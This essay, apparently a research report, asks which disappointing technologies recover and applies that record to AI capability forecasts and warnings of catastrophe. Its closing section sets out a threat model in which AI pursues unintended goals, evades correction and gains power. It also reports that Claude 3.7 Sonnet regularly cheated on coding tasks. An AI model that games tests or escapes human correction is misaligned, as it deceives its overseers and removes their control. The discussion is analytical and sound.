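A recovery rate matters less if people can tell in advance which crashed technologies will come back. Defenders of a disappointing technology tend to point to four signs: something still works, researchers know what went wrong, the tools they depend on are getting cheaper, and companies are still investing. The table gives a rough judgement of each sign in the first few years after the crash.

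| Technology | Something still worked | Obstacle had a name | Tools getting cheaper | Companies carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Recovered* | | | | |
| Monoclonal antibodies | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Antisense drugs | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Machine translation | partly | yes | yes | partly |
| Speech recognition | partly | yes | yes | partly |
| *Doubtful* | | | | |
| Virtual reality | yes | yes | yes | partly |
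| Stationary fuel cells | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| *Not delivered* | | | | |
| Animal-to-human transplants | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Haemoglobin blood substitutes | yes | yes | partly | yes |

Blood substitutes, the clearest failure of the eight, showed all four signs at least in part, and animal transplants showed three. On this evidence, the case for optimism about blood substitutes in about 2001 was as good as the case for optimism about machine translation in 1966. Anyone who fills in such a table today also knows which technologies recovered, and may be tempted to score those more generously.

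#### A result that kept working

When the antibody drugs failed, an older antibody, OKT3, was still helping patients. Doctors had used it since 1986 to stop the body from rejecting a transplanted kidney. Antisense had Vitravene, an eye injection that American regulators had licensed in 1998 for a viral infection in people with AIDS. Few patients needed it for long, because better HIV drugs made the infection rare, but it showed that antisense could work in people. In speech recognition, machines of the 1960s could identify spoken digits if one person said them slowly and clearly.

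A small success at least shows that a field's basic idea isn't wrong, so it seems sensible to check for one, but blood substitutes had that kind of success too. American regulators licensed one for anaemic dogs in 1998, and South African doctors could use a related product in surgery from 2001. These products did carry oxygen, but they failed later, larger trials because of their other effects.

Of the eight technologies, only animal transplants lacked this sign, a result that kept working. No patient had ever lived for long with an animal's organ, although surgeons routinely used heart valves made from treated pig tissue. If those valves count, all eight technologies had such a result, and the sign cannot distinguish the ones that recovered from the ones that stayed down.

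#### An obstacle with a name

Researchers in all eight fields could identify what was wrong. Mouse antibodies provoked an immune reaction. Antisense strands broke down quickly and had trouble getting into cells. Virtual reality headsets were heavy, and the picture lagged behind the wearer's head movements, which made people sick. Fuel cells cost too much and wore out too soon. Because the obstacle was known in every failure as well as every success, the likelihood ratio is one, and knowing the obstacle should not change the estimated odds of recovery.

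Optimists can mistake a known obstacle for the only one. In the 1990s, people working on animal transplants knew that human blood contains antibodies to a sugar on pig cells, and that these antibodies can destroy a pig organ within hours, a reaction called hyperacute rejection. A member of the British body that regulated the work told Brown and a colleague that clinical use had seemed close: "we just had to get over hyperacute rejection". Researchers found ways to prevent that reaction, but slower kinds of rejection then destroyed the organs. Another member admitted being one of many who did not realise how long the work would take.

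Pessimists can be misled by their assumptions about how a technology would have to work. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that good automatic translation was impossible because a computer would have to know about the world. To translate "the box was in the pen", it would need to know that a box may fit inside a child's playpen but not a writing pen. He was right that meaning often depends on such knowledge, but he assumed that somebody would have to write it all down. Later programs learned enough of it from how words occur together in billions of sentences.

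*Technology Forecasting*, an essay on gwern.net, describes a typical mistake of pessimists. They consider only one way a technology could work, find a step that looks too hard, and conclude that it will never happen. But a technology may have many possible routes, and it needs only one of them. This fits machine translation, but it fits animal transplants poorly because an organ has to survive every kind of rejection.

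A field's chance of success can depend heavily on whether it has many routes to its goal or many obstacles on a single route. Suppose a pig organ faces four obstacles and researchers have a 70% chance of overcoming each. The chance that they overcome all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If there are four routes to good translation, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Both calculations assume that the chances are independent, which they rarely are. It helps to ask which situation a field is in, but people at the low point often don't know. The transplant researchers had listed one obstacle and did not know how many more would follow.

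The harmful property of blood substitutes was hard to separate from the useful one. The iron in haemoglobin that picks up oxygen also binds nitric oxide, which keeps blood vessels relaxed. Haemoglobin removes much more nitric oxide when it is loose in the blood than when it is inside red blood cells, so the vessels tighten, blood pressure rises, and the heart may suffer. Companies tried making the molecules larger or altering them to react less with nitric oxide, but nobody produced a version that regulators thought safe enough. Antibody researchers had an easier problem, because the part of a mouse antibody that provokes the immune system is mostly separate from the part that binds the target.

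Perhaps a better test is whether researchers can remove the harmful part and keep the useful one, rather than whether the obstacle has a name. This test fits these two cases well, but it comes from looking back at them, so it needs to be tried on other technologies before anyone relies on it.

#### Cheaper tools

Falling costs come closer to distinguishing the technologies that recovered from those that stayed down. Translation, speech recognition and virtual reality all needed more computing than anyone could afford when they crashed, and computing kept getting cheaper. An observer could have foreseen this, because in 1965, a year before the ALPAC report, the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. Antibody and antisense companies similarly benefited from better methods for copying and making DNA.

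Most technologies get no such help. Scientific American's *The Downside of Tech Hype* argues that few improve enough to become commercial products, and that excessive hype distracts people from asking what improvement is still needed. Even falling costs help only if they affect whatever is holding the technology back. Genetic engineering let companies make haemoglobin in bacteria instead of extracting it from cows or old donated blood. But supply had never been the main difficulty, and the new haemoglobin still tightened blood vessels.

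Cheaper components can help a technology's competitors more than the technology itself. The electronics in fuel cell systems became cheaper after 2001, but the prices of solar panels and batteries fell much faster, and a household that might have bought a fuel cell could buy those instead.

The computing cases give some reason to take this sign seriously where it applies. Even so, an observer in 1966 would have needed to know that machine translation was held back by a lack of computing power. Bar-Hillel thought it lacked knowledge, and ALPAC recommended more research into how language works. Almost nobody proposed waiting for computers a million times faster and then training them on large amounts of text.

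#### Companies that carried on

In two of the medical counts, industry involvement seems to be a very good sign. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, promising findings reached human testing about eight times as fast when at least one author worked for a company. The margin of error runs from three to nineteen times, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. For 70 of the 88 cancer articles, Waters and Prasad could tell whether industry had helped with funding. Doctors later adopted the treatments in 5 of the 11 articles with industry funding (45.5%) and 6 of the 59 without it (10.2%).

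The cancer figures rest on so few articles that a single one changes the 45.5% by nine points. Of the five that succeeded, one appeared about two months before regulators approved the drug, and two others are about the same prostate cancer treatment. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could be much smaller than it looks.

It is also unclear whether company involvement helps a treatment succeed. Company money pays for trials that a university can't afford, so it may speed up a treatment that would have worked anyway. Companies also prefer to fund ideas that already look likely to succeed or are close to being sold. Neither count can separate these explanations. Both counts recorded industry's involvement when researchers published the promise. Almost none of these ideas had crashed by then, so the figures don't show what it means if a company stays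 after a crash.

Kapoor and Klueter studied what happened after crashes by counting patents on antibodies and gene therapy. To identify when the setbacks occurred, they calculated the ratio of negative to positive words in each of more than 7,000 newspaper and scientific journal articles. The ratio rose steeply for antibodies between 1989 and 1992 and for gene therapy between 1999 and 2002. It jumped again for antibodies in 2006, when an experimental drug from the company TeGenero caused organ failure in six people, but fell back the next year because the problem was confined to one product.

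In the three years after the setbacks, organisations applied for 24% fewer antibody patents and 11% fewer gene therapy patents than before. Large drug companies cut back in both fields, but universities and other public research bodies did not. According to the statistical model's coefficients, gene therapy patents from public research bodies rose by about 15%, while those from large drug companies fell by about 23% and those from younger biotechnology firms by about 29%. Patents are an imperfect measure of research because some organisations patent far more readily than others, but the contrast is large.

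Large companies were leaving both fields shortly before they recovered, or some years before in the case of gene therapy. Anyone who concluded from this that the technologies had failed would have been wrong both times. Companies listed on the stock market cut back sharply, while privately owned ones showed no clear change. In gene therapy, patents fell by about a quarter in countries where investors can move money easily and rose by about a tenth where they can't. There is no obvious reason for a technology to have better prospects in France than in Switzerland, so the differences probably reflect how much pressure investors could put on each organisation.

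Companies can also persist too long with a technology, as some did with blood substitutes. Baxter gave up, but two smaller companies, Northfield Laboratories and Biopure, kept going for about ten years after the 1998 trial. Each had little else to sell, so each had a strong reason to continue even if the evidence was poor. Machine translation had much less support from industry after ALPAC. Systran, one of the few companies to persist, began in 1968 with a handful of staff and was soon translating Russian for the US Air Force.

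#### Why some fields keep going

Few researchers have studied why some fields survive disappointment and others don't. Shi and Herniman complain that academics have mostly confirmed that hype cycles exist, without explaining why hype rises and falls. Van Lente and colleagues compared three technologies and found that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. For instance, people may lose faith in one product while still believing in the broader goal it was meant to serve.

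Stationary fuel cells fit that description. After 2001 people expected less of the technology itself, but they still believed that the world would need cleaner and more local sources of power, and that belief continued to justify the work. The hype had also created structures that were hard to dismantle, such as regular conferences and public research programmes. The European Union set aside €2.8 billion for hydrogen and fuel cell projects after the disappointment had begun. A separate study of the hydrogen boom found that disappointment did most damage where high hopes had not led to lasting institutions or long-term commitments.

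Organisations in the field still reacted differently. Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012), in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, traced the differences to how fuel cells fitted into an organisation's strategy, how much the organisation depended on outside approval, and what role it played in the field. A company that sells boilers, for example, can let a fuel cell project lapse more easily than one that makes only fuel cells.

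Brown describes how support collapses in a field that has less to hold it together. Promoters exaggerate to attract money and allies. As doubts grow, they have to make bigger promises to keep those allies, until they can no longer do so and support suddenly collapses. Many of the people involved then move to a newer field that has not yet disappointed anyone. This fits animal-to-human transplants in Britain, where funding disappeared almost overnight although the scientific problems had built up over years.

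These studies explain why people stay in a field, but they don't show whether its technology will work. Persistence helps, since nobody could have rescued gene therapy if every laboratory had closed. But people can have equally strong reasons to persist in a field that never succeeds. Biopure kept finding investors for its blood substitute until 2009, when it filed for bankruptcy without having won American approval to sell it for human use.

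## What the record implies for forecasts of AI capability

The history of other technologies gives AI forecasters only a starting point. They also have AI's own record of promises and, by December 2026, a great deal of direct evidence about what AI can do. Most of this evidence bears on whether AI will become very capable, and less of it on when.

### What AI researchers promised

Muehlhauser found one main period of hype about AI's boldest promise, a machine with the general abilities of a person. It began in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and was over by about 1973. For this promise, the finding doesn't fit the claim, often made by sceptics, that AI has always overpromised.

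Some forecasts from those years deserve their reputation for overoptimism. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would set off an explosive advance in science. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. Minsky, who died in 2016, said in 1961, at age 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime".

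Other famous forecasts sound wilder out of context. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service, so it isn't clear that he meant a machine equal to a person. The *Life* article that credited Minsky with a forecast he denied making also called Alan Turing "Ronald". It claimed that the robot Shakey could travel about the moon for months, when Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor.

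The optimists didn't convince everyone, either. John Pierce, the Bell Labs scientist who later attacked machine translation and speech recognition, argued with Minsky on a panel in 1961. Minsky was willing to bet that a computer already in use could read print faster than a person, if somebody programmed it properly. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?", and wondered whether he would live to see it. He died in 2002, six years after banks began using neural networks to read checks, though on far faster machines than the one Minsky had in mind.

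Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made one of the best forecasts of the period. He wrote in 1963 that imitating the brain's network of cells was an important line of research with a long future, but that he did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two. He was right about both. Muehlhauser, with the benefit of hindsight, guesses that if he had studied the field at the time for less than fifteen hours, mostly with optimists, he might or might not have believed the hype. After more than forty hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce.

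Opinion in the 1972 survey was also divided. The 27% who expected human-level machines within twenty years were wrong, and the 32% who said twenty to fifty years were also too early by most definitions. Events have not yet refuted the 42% who expected a longer wait. So even near the end of the hype, almost three-quarters of the people working in or near the field thought human-level machines were more than twenty years away.

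Human-level AI then mostly dropped out of the discussion. In a collection of 65 published forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three from 1971 to 1992, all extrapolated from trends in computing power. People with similar interests gathered much of the collection, so they may have missed other forecasts. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, which were narrow commercial products. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but closed with researchers worrying that the work didn't justify the excitement.

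AI has therefore been oversold at least twice, but only one of those episodes involved forecasts of human-level AI, and a minority of experts made them. That episode is a reason for caution about today's similar forecasts, but one case is too few to give a base rate.

### How evidence changes the starting estimate

The earlier rule for updating odds works for any evidence, not just news of hype. The new odds equal the starting odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the technology works than if it doesn't.

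The Economist's figures imply that 40% of disappointing technologies on Gartner's charts recover. For a forecaster who starts from that rate, the odds that a technology works are 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. A research result that is ten times likelier if the technology works than if it doesn't raises the odds to 6.7, which is a probability of 87%. If the forecaster starts instead from 5%, the share of promising medical findings that led to a licensed treatment, the same result raises the probability to only 34%. A result a hundred times likelier would raise it to 84%.

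| How many times likelier the evidence is if the technology works | Starting from 40% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 40% | 5% |
| 10 | 87% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 98% |

These evidence strengths are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI. One of the two starting rates covers whole technologies that have already disappointed people, the other covers single findings that researchers have just announced, and neither covers human-level AI. People had already promised a lot from the cases in both groups, so lowering the 40% or 5% starting rate to account for hype counts the hype twice.

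The choice of starting rate matters a lot when direct evidence is weak. The optimist and the pessimist in the table are still more than 50 percentage points apart after the tenfold evidence, but less than 2 points apart after the thousandfold evidence. It made sense to rely heavily on the record of other technologies in 1960, when hardly any program did anything useful. It makes much less sense when AI can be tested on the task in question.

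It's easy to overstate the evidence, though. If two results are each ten times more likely if AI works than if it doesn't, together they are a hundred times more likely only if they are independent, and two theorems proved by similar models are not independent. The strength of the evidence also depends on the claim. A difficult proof is overwhelming evidence that AI can do difficult mathematics, but much weaker evidence that it will be able to run a hospital ward.

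Citing the recovery of neural networks as a precedent for AI causes a similar problem, because today's AI consists mostly of neural networks. If their success since 2012 has already raised the starting estimate, it can't count again as direct evidence. Without them, the remaining precedents are gene therapy and mRNA vaccines, and mRNA vaccines never crashed before they worked.

The same objection applies to machine translation and speech recognition, two of the eight crashed technologies compared earlier, because they recovered through much the same methods. Leaving both out lowers the share that clearly recovered from 50% (four of eight) to 33% (two of six). This correction is probably too harsh, since it removes only successes. It also makes little difference unless the direct evidence is very weak. If the evidence multiplies the odds by ten, as above, a starting probability of 50% rises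 to 91% and one of 33% rises to 83%.

### The slump predicted in 2024 and 2025

Recent scepticism about AI has mostly concerned generative AI, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that produce text, pictures or computer code on request. In the summer of 2024 many commentators thought enthusiasm for it was fading. *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (Goldman, 2024), an article in Fortune, called the change painful but "not a bad thing". The New Statesman (2024) compared a fall in technology shares that July with the start of the dot-com crash in March 2000, which few people recognised at the time. The Economist's article on AI's fading hype ended by recommending "easy come, easy go" as a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle.

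In September 2024 the chipmaker Nvidia lost $279 billion of market value in a day, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble* (Hiltzik, 2024), published in the Los Angeles Times, gathered the case against AI. One chief executive had found an AI tool 60% right and 40% wrong. In a British study of 1,020 mammograms, human experts caught 18 cancers that the AI missed, while the AI caught two that the experts missed. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise American productivity by only about 0.5% over ten years. Hiltzik concluded that it would not be surprising if the whole vision of AI came to nothing.

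Gartner seemed to agree. In a June 2024 report, quoted in 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*, it said that generative AI had passed its peak and that it mostly "has yet to deliver its anticipated business value". Two months later, Gartner put generative AI on the way down in its chart of emerging technologies, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). By August 2025, Gartner had it in the trough of disillusionment (BigDATAwire, 2025).

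But Gartner was not predicting failure. One of its analysts told clients that the trough is where people find out how to make a technology work, but conceded that some technologies never leave it.

*Has the AI hype peaked?*, from the Spanish business school Esade, examined venture capital, new companies, web traffic, Google searches and news coverage to check whether generative AI had lost momentum. It found growth, except that press attention went up and down and visits to AI websites dipped in the middle of 2023, perhaps because students were on holiday. These measures show interest and money, not whether the technology works, but a crash is a fall in interest and money. In 2024, generative AI had disappointed many of its buyers without crashing, so it fits poorly in the group behind the 40% figure, and the stories of recovery after a crash don't describe its situation either.

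The most confident claim of a slump came a year later, after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The release followed a long build-up, and many users found the model disappointing. Hiltzik (2025), in *Say farewell to AI bubble, prepare for the crash*, called it "a bust" and wrote that the perception of AI's relentless march had come to a "screeching halt" that day. He may have been right about the product, but one disappointing release turned out to be almost worthless as evidence of where AI was heading.

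### What AI did next

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) traces AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 a model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school students. In 2026 models began solving open research problems, at first minor ones that perhaps nobody had tried hard to solve.

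In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of math problems that each carry a $1 million reward. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The answer is no, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The model worked for 88 hours and produced a 166-page solution. OpenAI used a model to verify the answer in the proof-checking language Lean.

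The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, notes that the proof builds on human work, an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and that other researchers dispute OpenAI's account of who did what. The proof also took at least $15 million worth of computing. Despite these qualifications, it is still evidence against the view that progress had halted in August 2025.

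A better objection is that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, so lacking them limits it less than one might have thought. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) describes the start of a "massive explosion" of mathematical output, but also imagines a future in which AI far surpasses human mathematicians and mathematical progress stalls anyway. Litt presents this future as a thought experiment and does not expect it to happen.

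Aaronson used to be a doubter. He recalls that twenty years ago, even the most sceptical computer scientists would have said that people should worry when AI started solving Millennium Prize problems. He objects to people who set a test, watch AI pass it, and then say that the test never mattered.

The complaint that sceptics keep moving the test is mostly fair, but sometimes a test really was a bad one. Many AI researchers of the 1950s thought that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Computers now beat every human player, but the programs that first did so could do almost nothing else, so people were right to change their minds about chess as a test. That reason for dropping a test is weaker for today's models, because the same kinds of model that prove theorems also write software and answer questions on almost any subject. Sceptics can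 avoid the suspicion of moving the test by saying in advance what would count as a pass, and why.

### More use, little measured effect on business

Evidence from businesses is much less dramatic. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart, based on a US Census Bureau survey, that appeared to show AI use falling at large American companies and so seemed to support the predicted slump. A year later, the programmer Simon Willison redrew the chart with newer figures in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) and found use rising in firms of every size. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks.

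Part of the increase since 2025 comes from a change in the survey. In November 2025 the bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods and services to AI used in any business function. Under the new question alone, the share for all American businesses rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the autumn of 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. So the growth is real, though three-quarters of businesses still reported no use.

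Using AI has so far not changed the number of people most firms employ. The Census Bureau asked businesses about this between November 2025 and February 2026, and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% saw no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to productivity or employment over the previous three years. Those who used it themselves averaged an hour and a half a week, which may have been too little to show what it could do. Still, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is nearly three times the gain Acemoglu forecast for the American economy, in less than a third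 of the time, though executives may well be optimistic about their own firms.

These surveys predate the mathematical results of the summer and autumn of 2026, so they provide little evidence about the newest models. But later figures from Gartner also show businesses adopting AI slowly. In one of its surveys, only 22% of organisations had successfully spread AI across several business units. Gartner (2026) reported in October that 17% had deployed AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of such projects by the end of 2027. It also said that customers' worries had shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and worth the money.

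Acemoglu's low forecast has therefore held up much better than Hiltzik's prediction of a screeching halt. A technology can improve very fast while most companies are still working out how to use it.

A financial crash is also still possible. By the end of 2025, even the heads of Google and OpenAI were acknowledging an AI bubble, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025). Gartner (2026) calculated that the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending and financing and earn a 12% return. It estimated that more than $3.5 trillion of their investment could be at risk of a write-down if they keep spending at the current pace. But radio kept working while the Radio Corporation of America's shares lost 97% of their value, and AI models would still be able to prove theorems after a crash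 in AI shares.

### One sceptic's record

The programmer Dan Luu is one of the few people to have checked a prominent AI sceptic's predictions one by one. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* covers the most widely cited sceptic Luu had come across, and Luu found nearly all of Zitron's predictions wrong. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. He also said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini app was so unrealistic that someone should have been fired over it, but the app reached 750 million.

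In 2022 Luu reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and found that these optimists were generally wrong too. Luu found that 7% of Ray Kurzweil's predictions had come true, while Kurzweil's admirers often give a figure of 86% for the same predictions. In 2001 Kurzweil expected people to have unlimited lifespans by 2011.

Luu acknowledges that the review of Zitron has limits. ChatGPT compiled the list of predictions, Luu left out those too vague to test, and Luu thinks some errors almost certainly remain. Zitron is also no more typical of sceptics than Kurzweil is of optimists. Confident and extreme claims attract large audiences, so the best-known sceptics and optimists may be among the least accurate. Zitron's record shouldn't be held against careful sceptics.

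### How soon

The evidence from 2026 outweighs most doubts based on hype about whether AI can become very capable in areas where answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming. It is weaker evidence of when that will happen. Gene therapy, mRNA vaccines and neural networks each took decades to deliver, including ten to sixteen years after the main technical advance, such as altered mRNA or backpropagation.

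The record supports patience, but it doesn't translate directly into a date for AI. Gene therapies and vaccines had to pass years of trials, while a company can release new software to millions of people in a day. It is also unclear which year to count from. Neural networks have produced useful results since 1996, so the question now is how far today's systems are from human-level ability, and none of the three histories measures that distance. Progress can also be fast after a long wait, as it was for mRNA vaccines after 2019.

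Forecasters who know the field well still disagree by a decade or more. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost everything, was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

His argument starts from mathematics. AI does best at well-defined problems whose answers can be checked, and he thinks most AI research is of that kind, because a company can test whether a new method trains a better model and doesn't need a beautiful theory. He also points to signs that the process has started. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that work on well-defined tasks was going twice as fast as a year earlier, and it attributed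 most of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees no sign of such self-improvement. He partly agrees, saying he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic abilities to learn, that this makes them less productive, and that people who think current models could already do all office work are "totally wrong". His forecast depends on AI research removing that weakness.

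In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. He thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, put the chance of the same outcome before 2029 at over 50%.

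Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about a feedback loop. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data. Better AI finds more efficient ways to use them, which produces still better AI, and so on. Kokotajlo expects this loop to speed up progress dramatically once AI does all the research. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that the gains would last long.

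Past hype can't settle this, because no earlier technology did its own research, but it helps explain why 20% is a respectable answer and 1% would be hard to defend. The history is a reason to start out very doubtful about dates, but a forecaster still has to take account of what AI did in 2026. Patel notes that Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that either one is high enough to need a serious plan.

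Some of their predictions will be tested soon. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the video game store Steam, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. If it isn't, that alone won't show his forecast was bad, since he gives that outcome almost the same chance. But a sceptic could fairly ask him to lower his odds for 2028.

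## What the record implies for warnings of AI catastrophe

Gene therapy, mRNA vaccines and neural networks all proved useful in ways that many people had stopped expecting or had never expected. People who warn of AI catastrophe claim that AI will work and do terrible harm, and a lesson about unexpected benefits doesn't obviously apply to that claim.

### From capability to catastrophe

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, finds three links in the usual argument for catastrophe and traces them to I. J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence, and superintelligence to "lethal misalignment", in which the machine's goals turn out to be incompatible with human survival. That last link contains several steps of its own, so a fuller version looks like this:

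1. AI becomes far more capable than people at most things.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
3. People fail to notice or correct this in time.
4. The systems gain enough power over the physical world to do enormous harm.
5. They use that power, and billions of people die or humanity permanently loses control of its future.

The three recoveries are relevant only to the first step. They may be a reason to expect more from AI, but they are no evidence of what goals an AI would have or whether anyone could switch it off.

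Suppose one forecaster gives the first step a 40% chance and, if it happens, gives all the later steps a 10% chance of following, for an overall risk of 4%. A second forecaster agrees about the first step but gives the later ones only a 1% chance, for a risk of 0.4%. If AI's recent results persuade both to raise the first step to 90%, their estimates become 9% and 0.9%. These still differ by a factor of ten, and more news about capability won't change that unless it also changes the forecasters' minds about the later steps.

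So people can expect very capable AI and still doubt that it will be dangerous. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) take roughly this position in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which they wrote for the AI company Mechanize in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book compares training an AI to evolution. Nobody watching our ancestors evolve could have predicted that people would enjoy ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's goals will be just as hard to predict from its training. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could only adjust genes, which contain nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison, since a child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will probably come to think so too.

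This is a good objection to the evolution analogy, but it doesn't show that training reliably works. Well-raised children sometimes cheat, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks although nobody wanted it to.

The third step depends on whether people will get more than one chance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to escape, and that the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between the two. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI to spend time in that range, where people can see problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Much depends on how long that period lasts. It could be short if AI research speeds up as sharply as Daniel Kokotajlo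 expects, so Erdil's doubts about the feedback loop behind that speedup also support his optimism about safety.

On the fourth step, the physicist Richard Jones points out in *The slow road to digital matter* that Ray Kurzweil relied on Drexler's nanotechnology to connect superintelligence to the physical world. Jones argues that if nanotechnology stalled because matter behaves differently at such a small scale, AI may not be able to rescue it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* also argues that physical limits and "natural checkpoints" would slow a rogue system. But some routes to disaster need no new physics. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and the crippling of power or water systems. A malicious person could use AI for any of these even if the AI had no goals of its own, so they don't require the second and third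 steps.

### Exaggerated benefits and false alarms

A company that promises a cure by 2000 and fails has shown that its promises are unreliable, but its failure doesn't refute someone who warned that the treatment might kill people. A history of exaggerated benefits is therefore a weak reason to dismiss warnings, and in some ways a reason to take them more seriously.

Jesse Gelsinger died eighteen years before American regulators licensed a gene therapy for an inherited disease. The virus he received was far too crude to cure him, but it set off a fatal reaction, so a technology can do harm before it works. Enthusiasm made warning signs easier to miss, such as the sick monkeys that the researchers left out of the consent form. A later warning about gene therapy also proved right, since patients died after high doses of AAV, as Wilson's animal results had suggested they might.

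But gene therapy also gives the optimists some support. Researchers studied what had gone wrong and built safer vectors, which is the kind of trial and error that Barnett and colleagues expect to make AI safe. Trial and error worked for gene therapy because each accident was small enough to learn from.

A poor record on promises has some bearing on warnings, because the same people sometimes make both. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, notes that Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality. Bill Joy's fear of grey goo came from a book that also promised cures for cancer and the common cold. If a promise and a warning both assume that a machine will soon be enormously powerful, evidence against that assumption weakens both. For AI, the evidence of 2026 mostly supports that assumption.

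### The record of warnings

Sceptics can also point to a history of failed warnings. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor reviews a century of predictions that technology would soon end civilisation. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. By Landau-Taylor's estimate, the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War had killed with pikes and muskets. In 1950 Leo Szilard popularised the idea of a cobalt bomb with unusually long-lasting fallout, and many people came to fear that a nuclear war would leave the planet lifeless. In 1968 the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. Four years later, *The Limits to Growth* argued that industry would exhaust its raw materials and poison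 the world.

Landau-Taylor finds the same mistake each time. Somebody shows that a disaster is possible in principle, and others conclude, without enough evidence, that it is coming soon. The public waits twenty or thirty years and then loses interest. He thinks warnings about AI fit this pattern, but he still wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits.

Ehrlich and Baldwin were wrong, and their errors are a fair reason to distrust confident prophets. The other warnings on the list are harder to judge. Nobody has fought a large nuclear war, so predictions about its effects are mostly untested. Pollution eased partly because governments made factories clean up, as Landau-Taylor acknowledges, so warnings about it may have done some good. The chemist William Crookes warned in 1898 that the world would run short of nitrogen fertiliser and urged chemists to make it from air.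 A German factory was doing so by 1913, so it would be wrong to call his warning a false alarm.

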